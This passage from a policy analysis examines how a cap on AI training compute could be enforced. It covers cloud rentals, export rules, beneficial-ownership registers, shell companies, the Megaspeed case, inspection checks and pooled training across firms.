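The exemption depends on what the chips are doing, which is much harder to check than who is renting them. The same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. Suppose a cap had such an exemption and A told E that 50,000 of its 60,000 rented chips were for recommendations. A's total would fall from 140,000 to 90,000, and E could check the claim only by examining A's workloads, which A would want to keep secret. Drafters of a cap would do better to leave out exemptions based on what chips are used for and set the cap high enough for companies with large recommender systems.

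#### Due diligence

The agency says data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", which includes looking for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the covered countries. Tang reports that foreign data centres serving companies from those countries must also identify their end users.

Like the suspended Affiliates Rule, this duty makes a supplier investigate someone else's ownership. The burden is heavier for a cloud company than for a chip seller, because customers come and go and their owners can change mid-contract. A cap could reduce the work by requiring each large customer to declare its ultimate parent under penalty, so that the cloud company would only have to check the declaration for obvious errors.

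### Does the threshold apply to each customer?

The limit of twelve million TPP could apply to each covered customer or to all of a data centre's covered customers together. The preamble supports either reading, since the agency refers in one sentence to computing power supplied "to or for an entity" and in another to "significant volumes of compute to companies". The law firms differ in the same way. Wiley describes compute supplied to an entity, while Morrison Foerster describes compute supplied to companies.

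Counting all covered customers together seems the likelier meaning, because the threshold is an "aggregate" and the operator has to add up compute across a data centre, not across a customer's account. Morrison Foerster also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves covered customers from the rest, which treats those customers as one class. But the preamble alone does not settle the question, so a cautious operator would count them together until the agency clarifies it.

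The table compares the readings for three cases, in which every customer is Chinese and does nothing that the recommender exemption covers.

| Arrangement | Total compute | If each customer has its own threshold | If all covered customers share one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer rents 11.9 million TPP at one site | About 750 H100s | No licence | No licence |
| Ten customers each rent 11.9 million TPP at one site | About 7,500 H100s | No licence | Licence required |
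| One customer rents 11.9 million TPP at each of ten unlinked sites | About 7,500 H100s | No licence | No licence |

The per-customer reading would also encourage companies to split their rentals among subsidiaries. The ultimate parent determines whether a customer is covered, but that test does not add together customers with the same parent. On a literal reading, ten subsidiaries of one Chinese developer could each rent 11.9 million TPP in the same building without any of them exceeding the threshold. The small-order limit in the Diffusion Rule had the same flaw.

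The choice of reading makes no difference in the last row, because the rule adds up compute by place. A customer that spreads its rentals over enough places stays under the threshold at each one. A Chinese developer that wanted A's 60,000 rented chips would need 80 such sites and many contracts, but the rule's way of counting wouldn't prevent this.

### "Linked data centers"

The agency anticipated part of this problem. The 12 million TPP can be at one data centre or across "linked data centers", which may be connected only digitally. According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites whose network lets them operate as one, sharing capacity and work and keeping copies of the same data.

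Some data centres are plainly linked. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product that joins two sites 83 kilometres apart with 12 strands of optical fibre and presents them to customers as a single cluster. A test based on distance or separate addresses would have missed that link.

Deciding who is responsible for rented compute is harder when the customer links the sites. Suppose a developer rents from ten unrelated cloud companies, each just below the threshold, and connects the sites with its own software. If the sites' 7,500 H100s could work together at 40% of full speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is almost a quarter of the training compute at which California's law starts to treat a company as a frontier developer. In practice, ordinary internet connections would slow the training considerably. The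 sites would arguably be linked once the developer connected them, but each operator sees only its own machines and may not know the others exist, in which case it probably has no duty to apply for a licence.

A developer can run a finished model at several sites without linking them. Each site can hold a copy and answer different users' requests, so ten separate sites are almost as useful as one large site. The agency says it is concerned with both training and running advanced models, but a test of how data centres are connected mainly suits training.

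The rule covers sending chips abroad or transferring them within a foreign country, so a data centre in Virginia that rents American-bought chips to a Chinese company seems to fall outside it. According to Tang, a bill by the Republican congressman Michael Lawler that has passed the House of Representatives would extend export controls to remote access.

A compute cap can add up everything that one company rents, wherever it is. A's total would then be the same whether or not the ten sites are connected, though the connections would still affect what A can do with the sites.

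### Reactions to the rule

John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, called the rule an important step and said it would close loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026).

Other reactions concern how the government made the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The government also issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions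 on sale of AI chips abroad* that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies.

For a cap, whether companies can apply the text matters more than who drafted it, and Morrison Foerster is more useful on that question. The firm expects major implications for a broad set of industries and suggests companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up compute. It also calls the agency's assertions about the legality of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies "contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice have an interest in that dispute. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, so most of the industry's detailed response is still to come.

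The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the agency sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. These reports could help a regulator locate a group's chips, but they do not by themselves show who rents them.

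### Lists of users and checks on customers

The January 2026 rule on H200 exports to China addresses remote use through the buyer of the chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's notice in the Federal Register, case-by-case review covers chips below 21,000 TPP and below 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States, according to Pillsbury. Because the 50% limit applies per product, not per buyer, splitting an order among several Chinese companies doesn't get around it, but the limit also doesn't prevent one company from taking the whole amount.

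The buyer must have procedures to know its customers and to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The application must also identify remote users. This list is useful to a regulator because the agency receives it before the buyer receives the chips. The same agency also receives every applicant's list, so an official could notice if A appeared on the lists of five cloud companies. But the list only shows who is expected to use the chips at the time of the application. For a cap, the operator would have to add the number of chips each user has and keep those numbers up to date.

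The Commerce Department proposed a more general system in January 2024. It would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report certain large training runs. The department was concerned that foreign actors could rent machines to train models for cyberattacks, and that foreign resellers made these actors hard to identify (Justia, 2024). The requirement to report training runs was based on the 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked.

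The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* defines a customer as an individual or entity that "contracts with" the cloud company. It defines a beneficial owner as an individual who has at least 25% of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. Both definitions would need changes under a cap. If A rents through a reseller, the reseller signs the contract and is E's customer. And if A is a listed company with scattered shareholders, no individual may own 25% of it. A1 might then name its own chief executive as the person in control and A2 might name a different one, so an official comparing the names would not see that the two belong together. The form should ask for the ultimate parent as well as the individual. (Customers that lie about both are a problem for the rules on shell companies.)

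### Why the records must be combined

Even if every cloud company checks its customers perfectly, none of them can see a customer's total compute. Suppose A owns 80,000 chips and rents 30,000 more from each of five providers, for a total of 230,000. Each provider knows who A is but sees only the 30,000 chips it supplies, and correctly concludes that this number is below the cap. A could report its total, but a regulator that suspected a false report could check it only against the records of all five providers.

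The records also need dates. If A rents 60,000 chips from E in January and 60,000 from another provider in February, adding the two providers' annual peaks gives 120,000, although A never rented more than 60,000 at once. Daily figures for each customer, labelled with its ultimate parent, would let the regulator add up what each corporate group rents on the same day, so that it neither misses large users nor wrongly accuses companies that are under the limit.

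Such a register would reveal a good deal about a developer's business. A sudden rise in A's rentals would suggest that a large training run had begun, and the later fall would suggest when a new model might appear. A rival could also estimate A's costs from the quantities rented. The danger is greatest if the providers can read one another's entries, because some of them, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop models that compete with their customers'.

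The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected to the 2024 proposal partly because most of the cloud companies it covered are also "remote computing services" under the Stored Communications Act, which protects the privacy of the customer records they hold (CDT 2024). An agency that tried to build the register by regulation alone could therefore be challenged in court. A legislature that enacts a cap can write the necessary exception into the same statute, and it should say which fields the exception covers.

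The register needs only the customer's name, its ultimate parent, the provider, the number of H100-equivalents and the dates, not the models, the data or the code. It could also leave out customers renting fewer than 500 H100s. Renting that many costs about $8.8 million a year at an assumed price of $2 per H100 per hour, so this threshold would exclude nearly all private individuals and most small firms. Each provider would have to apply the threshold to a customer's whole group, because otherwise a group could avoid it by opening hundreds of small accounts.

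Certificates would let providers enforce the cap without seeing the register. A, which owns 80,000 chips, would apply to the regulator and receive a certificate to rent the 20,000 left under the cap. A could use the whole certificate with E or divide it among several providers, and each provider would refuse to supply more than its share. E would learn how much A may rent from it, which is in their contract anyway, and nothing about A's other suppliers. If A sold some of its own chips or ended a rental, the regulator could issue a new certificate for the difference.

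Requiring a certificate would delay rentals. Developers often rent extra chips at short notice, which would be impossible if a certificate took two weeks, so the system would have to answer most requests automatically. The regulator would also hold a daily record of the whole industry's compute, which would be an obvious target for spies and for employees with ties to a rival company. It should publish only totals, delete the daily entries once it can no longer use them to bring a case, and log every search its staff make.

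## Finding the owners behind shell companies

A register of rentals, like any test of ownership or control, depends on companies naming their real owners. Suppose a former employee of A sets up a new company, S, which buys 100,000 H100s with A's money and declares the former employee as its only owner. An inspector who relies on that declaration will treat S as an independent company exactly at the cap, even though A decides what every chip does.

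Beneficial-ownership laws are meant to identify the person behind a shell company. Governments developed them mainly to fight money laundering, tax evasion and corruption, and a compute regulator can use the resulting registers. However, owners can easily stay below the usual ownership threshold, and most registers have recorded what companies reported without checking it. A regulator will often learn more by finding out who paid for the chips and who uses them.

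### Nominees, trusts and layers

A nominee appears in the share register but holds the shares for someone else. The former employee would sign a private declaration that S's shares belong to A, and perhaps an undated transfer form that A could complete whenever it wanted the shares back. Neither document goes to the company register. A can also hire a nominee director, who sits on S's board and follows A's instructions. Company agents, the firms that set up companies for clients, sell both services legally in many countries. Some clients buy them for ordinary reasons, such as a law that requires a local director.

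In a trust, a trustee legally owns the shares but must manage them for other people, the beneficiaries. If the trust is discretionary, the trustee decides who receives money and when, so no beneficiary has a fixed percentage that an official could compare with a threshold. The person who set up the trust may still steer it by writing a letter of wishes or keeping the power to replace the trustee.

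Layers of companies mainly delay the inspector. Say a Singapore company owns S, a British Virgin Islands company owns the Singapore one, and two more layers follow in other countries. The inspector has to get an answer about one layer before knowing where to send the next request. If each answer takes six months, four layers take two years. Each layer might cost A a few thousand dollars a year.

### What the law requires

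The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. Since it tightened its Recommendation 24 in March 2022, countries have had to require companies to identify their beneficial owners. A public body must also hold this information, unless the country has another way of getting it just as quickly. Nominees must either hold a licence or disclose whom they act for. The FATF made similar changes for trusts in 2023.

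Most laws require a company to identify its beneficial owners in three steps. The company first names anyone who holds at least 25% of its shares or votes, the highest threshold the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) allows. It then names anyone who controls the company by other means. If it finds nobody, it names a senior manager instead.

Now suppose A replaces the former employee with five friendly investors, who each hold 20% of S. None reaches 25%, so the first step finds nobody. The second step should lead to A, but only if someone discloses the side agreement. If nobody does, S names its chief executive, and an official who searches the register for A finds no link to S.

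A lower threshold makes A recruit more people. It would need seven holders to stay under a 15% threshold, eleven for 10% and 21 for 5%. The UK's threshold is more than 25%, so four holders with exactly 25% each would be enough there. Each additional holder is another person who might reveal the arrangement or refuse to give the shares back.

Banks and company agents have to identify a client's beneficial owners too. The bank's check may be more useful, because S's bank can see where the $2.5 billion for the chips came from. But banks look for signs of crime, and a large payment from a well-known AI developer may not look suspicious.

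#### The European Union

The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, sets the ownership threshold at 25% or more, while the previous directive used more than 25%. The European Commission can lower the threshold to 15% for types of company with a higher risk of money laundering. Large holders of AI chips may not be among those types, so a compute law should set its own threshold.

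The regulation measures ownership by multiplying the stakes along a chain of companies, and it requires a separate check for anyone who controls those companies. It lists informal agreements, family ties and nominee arrangements as possible means of control. The five investors would therefore have to disclose their arrangement with A, though an inspector would still need evidence of it if they lied.

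The public can see less of this information than before. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened the registers to everyone, holding that general access interfered too much with privacy and the protection of personal data. A company, Sovim, and an individual had brought the case against Luxembourg's register. After the ruling, several countries closed their registers to the public. The court accepted that journalists and campaigners working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in access, and a 2024 directive gave member states until July 2026 to provide that access.

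The ruling does not stop a government agency from using the registers, but the compute law should name its regulator as one of the authorities with access. The law should also give researchers a way to get access, since reporters and analysts have uncovered much of what is publicly known about hidden buyers of AI chips.

#### The United States

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report anyone who held 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that handles financial crime, expected reports from about 32 million existing companies when reporting began in January 2024.

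In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must still report, and they do not have to name owners who are US persons. A could therefore form S in Delaware without reporting its owner to the federal register. A regulator could still ask S's bank who owns S, but it would first have to suspect S and would need the legal power to ask.

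### How well the checks work

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested company agents in a field experiment, published in 2014 as the book *Global Shell Games*. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company, they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries. They varied the emails at random. Some came from a supposed client in a rich country with little corruption, while others suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing, offered extra money or mentioned the international rules.

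Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules did not make agents more likely to follow them.

At those rates, if ten agents had replied to A, about two would have offered it a company without asking for any documents. The researchers never completed a purchase, so some of those agents might have asked for documents later. The experiment also took place before the FATF tightened its standard, so the figures may overstate the problem today. But A can choose its agent and needs only one careless one, so better average compliance would not stop it.

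The UK opened its register of company owners in 2016, but the registrar, Companies House, had little power to check or reject what companies filed. *The Companies We Keep* (2018), an analysis of the register by the campaign group Global Witness, found more than 4,000 listed owners under two years old, including one not yet born. The register also listed five people as controlling more than 6,000 companies between them.

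Parliament gave it that power in 2023, and the UK began requiring directors and owners to verify their identity in November 2025. This should remove the infants listed as owners. It would not remove the former employee who fronts for A, because verification confirms that he exists but not that he owns the company for himself.

Trusts are another gap. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), Arun Advani, Cesar Poux and colleagues studied a separate UK register of foreign companies that own property. Essential information about the owners was missing or hidden from the public for about 71% of the properties. Gaps in the law explained much of this, especially where the registered owner was a trustee. The FATF's 2022 review found that about half of the countries it covered had adequate laws on company ownership, but only 9% were effective overall.

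Disclosure also seems to deter some people. Global Witness found that new registrations of Scottish limited partnerships, which money launderers had used heavily, fell to about 80% below their peak after the partnerships had to name their owners. Some of those users may have moved to another type of company or another country. A compute law could prevent that by requiring every holder of chips to name its owners, whatever its legal form.

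The law can also require much more disclosure than a general company register, because it covers far fewer companies. For example, anyone with more than 5,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $125 million, could have to name every holder of 1% or more, every nominee agreement and the ultimate parent. A company would then need at least 101 holders, each with less than 1%, to keep them all off the list. A director should sign the declaration and face prosecution if it is false.

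### The EU's quotas for refrigerant gases

The closest precedent for companies splitting into separate entities under a cap is the EU's limit on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), strong greenhouse gases used in many refrigerators and air conditioners. Since 2015, the EU has limited the total that producers and importers may sell, measured by warming effect in tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The limit fell to 63% of the baseline in 2018 and 45% in 2021.

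Established companies received most of the quota based on their past sales. The rest went into a reserve, which was first divided equally among the companies that applied, up to the amount each had requested. Anyone who applied through several companies could therefore get more. With 100 applicants, each would get 1% of the reserve. If one of them registered nine more companies, it would have ten shares out of 109, or 9.2%, and everyone else would get slightly less.

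The advantage could also last, because every three years the Commission recalculated companies' quotas from what they had lawfully sold since 2015. A company that entered through the reserve could therefore become an established one with a quota based on its own sales.

According to UNEP's *International special issue 2019-20*, 1,699 companies reported to the EU for 2017, 33% more than the year before. Some were genuine new importers attracted by rising prices rather than fronts, but the Commission saw enough risk to change the rules.

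#### One owner, one applicant

The European Commission made the change in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/661* (2019). The preamble, which Gibraltar Laws reproduces, describes owners who register several companies to get more quota than a single company would receive. From then on, the Commission treated all companies with the same beneficial owner as one applicant. The company that had registered first received the quota, unless the owner chose another. The Commission could also require a company to name its beneficial owners.

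In 2020 the Commission's next decision on quotas listed 1,386 companies, according to Refindustry, a trade publication. The figure of 1,699 for 2017 counts every company that filed a report, not just those named in a decision, so the difference between the two does not show how many related companies the rule removed.

The industry thought the rule had helped. A spokesman for the refrigerant manufacturers' group EFCTC told Refindustry that the Commission had rigorously applied the beneficial-owner principle, so that legitimate companies received quotas. He also wanted national authorities to check each of the 1,386 companies before the end of the year. Cooling Post's *Member states must step up F-gas enforcement* reports the same appeal. The manufacturers had a commercial interest in these checks, since every new quota holder competes with them, but they probably would not have asked for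 them if they had trusted the list.

#### What evasion remained

The rule could not curb smuggling, because smugglers do not need a quota. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that illegal imports in 2018 came to more than 16% of the legal quota. In 2021, two years after the rule, the agency estimated the illegal trade at 20% to 30% of the legal trade. These estimates are weak evidence of the rule's effect, because the trade is hidden and a tighter limit had raised the reward for smuggling between those years.

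Poor records made smuggling easier. According to UNEP's publication, customs forms gave the weight of the gas while the quota was in tonnes of CO2, so officials had to convert one into the other. Nobody had to compare the companies' reports with customs data. A compute cap could have the same problem if customs forms describe a shipment only as "servers". The form should state the chip model and the number of chips, and the regulator should check both against the buyer's declaration.

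The rule also could not link companies whose declared owners were different people, such as an importer's brother or employee. EU legislators apparently did not think a test of common ownership was enough. When the EU replaced its HFC law in 2024, it allowed only one registered company per physical address, began charging €3 per tonne of quota, and required applicants to have three years' experience in a relevant trade.

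A compute cap should copy the principle but not the exact test. If A is a listed company, A1 and A2 may have no beneficial owner in common, so the law should combine companies that share either an ultimate parent or a beneficial owner. The address rule would be too strict, because one data centre can house the chips of dozens of unrelated companies. A shared office address is still a good reason to ask questions.

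Compute limits should lead to fewer shell companies than quotas on HFC refrigerants did, and an inspector can visit the ones that exist. A front company could collect an HFC quota before it had bought any gas, but under a compute limit, a shell company is useful to its owner only once it has chips, a building and a large supply of electricity.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, shows how little a share register can reveal about who controls a large chip buyer. US officials want to know whether it helped Chinese companies get around export controls, not whether it exceeded a cap. But an inspector enforcing a compute cap would also need to find out whether the formal owner is actually in charge.

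#### What the records establish

Megaspeed's filings list one owner, another Singapore company called Swiftdata, according to *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of a Chinese gaming business, and took its current name in March 2023. Swiftdata has owned all of it since later that year. The two companies list the same two officers, both Singapore citizens, and Swiftdata has the same address as one of the officers. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024.

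The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) describes Swiftdata as a shell company belonging to Megaspeed's director. Reporters looking for him traced Swiftdata's address to an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach him. A manager at Megaspeed said the director was never in the office and most of the other directors lived in China. When The Straits Times visited the director's listed home, a relative said he did not live there and was believed to be in China.

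None of this proves that he holds the shares for someone else. But the question matters because Megaspeed's purchases would have been illegal under US law if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary. Nvidia's compliance staff concluded that Megaspeed had "no China shareholders", which matches the register, but checking the register alone cannot reveal whether a shareholder is a nominee.

Cheong and Liang found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had pledged equipment to Apex, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns (*Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, 2026). The agreement dates from June 2024 and was still active in November 2026.

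AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Reuters later reviewed 110 internal contract approvals worth $13.3 billion. One entry shows a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems in a transaction with Apex, and another shows an order for 440 systems at $1.52 billion. Both equal about $3.45 million per system, so the deposit seems to have covered roughly the full price of the hardware. If each system was a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, a type Megaspeed advertises, the 615 systems would equal about 110,000 H100s, more than the cap in the example.

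#### What remains alleged

The most serious allegation is that Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) confirms a criminal investigation but mentions no charges. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department officially cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say in the notice that any had happened. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) notes that Singapore is still investigating too.

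Other evidence is suggestive. The New York Times reported that US officials who visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's former head. Her link to the site does not show that the chips came from Megaspeed. The internal records Reuters saw do not show any hardware reaching China.

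It is also unclear who ultimately owns the company. The research group C4ADS (2026) traced a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Thairath Online, summarising Bloomberg, reports that 7Road first sold the company to a British Virgin Islands firm controlled by Megaspeed's founder, and that this firm sold it to the director's shell company in November 2023. If that is right, the company changed hands twice in less than a year.

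Culper Research, a short-seller that would profit if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba had paid for Megaspeed's chips through Apex. The deposits Reuters found make the financing part of this claim more plausible. They do not show that Alibaba owned Megaspeed or that anyone broke the law, since customers often pay in advance for scarce computing power.

All three companies deny wrongdoing. Nvidia said in October 2025 that its staff had visited Megaspeed several times and found no evidence of diversion. Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and will contest the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Megaspeed says it follows the law, and CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive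 census" of its chips.

#### How a cap would treat it

Thairath Online reports that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwell. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the total is probably more than 200,000 H100-equivalents, or twice the cap in the example. A cap that counted only owned chips would apply to Megaspeed itself, and its owner's identity would matter only if he had other companies.

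A cap that counts chips against their user would depend less on the share register. If Apex had the right to use the 615 systems, their chips would count toward Alibaba's total, whoever owned Megaspeed. The inspector would still need the usage records, because the documents that Reuters saw do not identify the end users. The US government has been investigating since 2024 and blacklisted the company only in November 2026, so a compute regulator should be able to demand those records at once, without first proving ownership.

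### Checks an inspector can make

An inspector who suspects that S belongs to A should start by checking who pays for S's chips and their power, and who sends them work. A cannot run 100,000 chips without all three, so this evidence is harder to fake than a name on a register, which A can change for a few hundred dollars.

| Check | What to request | What would point to A | Possible innocent explanation |
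|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Bank records, loan agreements, deposits and guarantees | A's money bought the chips | A is a customer paying in advance |
| Staff | Payroll, and interviews with whoever runs the machines | S has no engineers, or A's engineers do the work | S pays a data centre company to run the chips |
| Addresses | Registered office, billing and delivery addresses | S shares an office with A's other suppliers, or nobody works there | Both use the same company agent |
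| Power | Electricity contract and monthly meter readings | A signed or guaranteed the contract | The landlord buys power for every tenant |
| Use | Job logs, user accounts and network records | A's staff choose what the chips run | A rents the chips openly and already reports them |

The best place to start is usually the payment for the chips. If S has little capital of its own, someone else paid for most of them, and the inspector should trace that money to its source. Transfers within a group can make this harder. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) mentions about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. An inspector should set aside payments within the group and look for money that came from outside it.

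Staff and addresses are quick to check but are weaker evidence. A New York Times reporter who visited the address listed for Speedmatrix in shipping records found a dilapidated storefront with a construction company's sign. Speedmatrix also had an office in a shopping mall, where an administrator could not say what the company did. But a firm that keeps its chips in other companies' data centres may need only a few employees. An empty office is a reason to examine the payments and the machines, but it should not be enough to count the chips toward any company's limit.

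An inspector can use the site's electricity supply to check whether the chips are where S says they are. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 100,000 of them draw about 140 megawatts when running. If S's site has a contract for only 30 megawatts, it can run about 21,000. The other 79,000 are switched off, in boxes or somewhere else. The inspector should then check serial numbers on running machines and come back unannounced, because a company can show boxed chips to one visitor and then ship them away.

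To decide whose total the chips count toward, the inspector should check the usage records for who created the accounts, who submitted the largest jobs and where the finished models went. S may be the only company named in the job logs, so the inspector should compare them with network traffic and with the accounts of A's staff. If S cannot or will not produce these records, the law should count its chips toward whoever paid for most of them until it does.

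## Counting independent companies that pool compute for one training run

The checks on S work because another company secretly controls it. Companies can also get around a cap together when none of them owns, controls or fronts for another. Suppose the cap is 100,000 H100-equivalents, and A, B and C are rival developers with different owners that each hold exactly that much. They agree to train one model across their three data centres and keep a copy each. They form no joint venture and rent nothing from one another, so each stays within the cap, but together they train the model on 300,000 H100-equivalents.

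To count the pooled chips together, the law needs a test for agreements between independent companies. Takeover law and futures regulation both have one, and bank regulation has a test for companies that would fail together. The law could also limit compute per training run instead of per company, regardless of who owns the chips.

### Acting in concert in takeover law

In the UK, an investor who acquires 30% of the votes in a listed company must normally offer to buy everyone else's shares for cash. Three investors could otherwise avoid this by buying 12% each, so the Takeover Panel, which regulates bids, adds together the shares of people who are "acting in concert". Under the Takeover Panel's *Instrument 2022 6B* (2022), these are people who have "an agreement or understanding (whether formal or informal)" and cooperate under it to gain or consolidate control of a company, or to defeat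 a bid for it. HSF Kramer's *Changes to the Takeover Code* (2023) explains that the Panel treats them as a single person, so the three investors would hold 36% and could have to make an offer. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2004/25/EC* (2004) likewise covers agreements that are "either express or tacit".

The UK Takeover Code automatically treats affiliates as acting in concert, according to the Takeover Panel's *Presumptions of the definition of acting in concert* (2022). It presumes the same of some other parties, such as companies linked by large shareholdings, unless they show otherwise. Where no presumption applies, the Panel needs evidence of an agreement or understanding. A compute cap could use the same three steps.

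That evidence doesn't have to be a signed contract. In March 2017 the Takeover Appeal Board found that the businessman David King had acted in concert with other investors who bought shares in Rangers, the Glasgow football club, around New Year 2015. It made this finding even though King had bought no shares personally and did not appear to control the company that bought them. CMS Law-Now's *Acting in concert revisited* (2017) concludes that there is no fixed way to form a concert party. The board's ruling required King to make an offer, but he did not do so until 2019, after the Takeover Panel had taken him to court. Because enforcement can take this long, a cap should count pooled chips from the day the regulator finds evidence of an agreement, as in disputes over control.

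Two limits in the takeover test would also be useful under a cap. The agreement must concern control of a particular company, so investors who only swap research are not acting in concert. A cap could similarly count companies together only if they agree to train a model together, which would leave A and B free to share safety findings or buy electricity jointly. The Panel also adds up only the investors' shares in the target company, not everything they own. The equivalent under a cap is to add up only the chips the companies commit to the joint run.

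Say A, B and C each hold 80,000 chips and commit 30,000 of them to the run. A will receive a model trained on all 90,000, so its total is its own 80,000 plus the 60,000 from B and C, or 140,000. A's total would be the same if the three had put those chips in a joint venture and shared the model. The rules for contracts and joint ventures need to match, because otherwise the partners could lower their totals by dissolving the venture, keeping the chips in their own names and signing a contract instead.

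### Position limits in US futures markets

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, limits how many contracts one trader may hold in certain commodities, so that nobody can corner the market. This is a close parallel to a compute cap, since it is a fixed quantity that a trader could exceed by using several accounts. Under the CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016), a trader must generally add together all positions that meet any one of three conditions:

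- the trader controls the trading decisions
- the trader owns 10% or more of the account
- the holder is acting with the trader under an express or implied agreement

The third condition would cover A, B and C even if they had put nothing in writing. According to an older text in the Code of Federal Regulations, the effect is to treat positions held under such an agreement as if they belonged to "a single individual".

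The CFTC lets an owner file a notice to claim an exemption from the 10% condition, which would otherwise group many unrelated companies. In this notice, described in a CFTC staff letter, a senior officer certifies that the owner meets the exemption's conditions. Broadly, the two businesses must trade independently, with separate systems and decision-makers, and must not know about each other's trades. An owner that misses the filing deadline has five business days to correct the mistake, counted from when it noticed or should have noticed it.

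A compute regulator could require a similar certificate with the disclosure of 10% stakes. A senior officer would certify that the two companies have separate training staff and code, and that neither can see the other's unreleased models. Honest companies could sign this in a day, and a false certificate would be easier to prove than a secret agreement.

The 2016 rule also required traders to combine positions when the trading was "substantially identical", according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *Recent CFTC Rule Changes*. The equivalent in AI would be two training runs with the same code, data and settings on the same days. Such a match would be a good reason to look for an agreement, but it would be weaker evidence of one than in futures trading, because developers often copy one another's published methods.

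### Connected borrowers in bank regulation

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, normally limits a bank's lending to any one borrower to 25% of the bank's core capital. Its *Large exposures* also applies the limit to groups of connected borrowers, because banks have failed after lending too much to one group. Borrowers are connected if one controls the other, or if financial trouble at one would probably leave the other unable to fund itself or repay its debts. The Bank for International Settlements' summary, *Large exposures standard*, gives the danger of "cascading failures" as the reason.

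The second test works badly for compute. Suppose that E, the cloud company that rents 60,000 of its 100,000 chips to A, earns most of its revenue from A. If A failed, E would probably fail too, so a bank would treat them as one borrower. Under a compute cap, the same test would count all of E's chips toward A's limit, including the 40,000 that A cannot use. It would also fail to group A, B and C, even though they train a shared model, because each could survive the bankruptcy of the other two.

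The test should be whether the companies contribute to the same model. A more technical test would treat companies as connected if one company's training run would stop when another withdrew. That would have worked for older training methods, in which a fault at one site held up all the others. But Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system that keeps training when a whole group of chips drops out. A, B and C could use such a system and truthfully say that none of them needed the others.

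### A test for pooled training

The table applies these ideas to facts that an inspector might find.

| Fact | Closest legal model | Treatment under a cap |
|---|---|---|
| The companies run one training job across their sites | Acting in concert | Count the pooled chips together |
| They exchange unreleased model weights during training | Express or implied agreement | Count the pooled chips together |
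| They pay jointly for a run | Acting in concert | Count the run toward each funder that will receive the model |
| Their runs use the same code, data and settings at the same time | "Substantially identical" trading | Investigate |
| One company depends on the other for most of its revenue | Connected borrowers | Investigate, and charge the customer only for the chips it rents |

(Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them has the model.)

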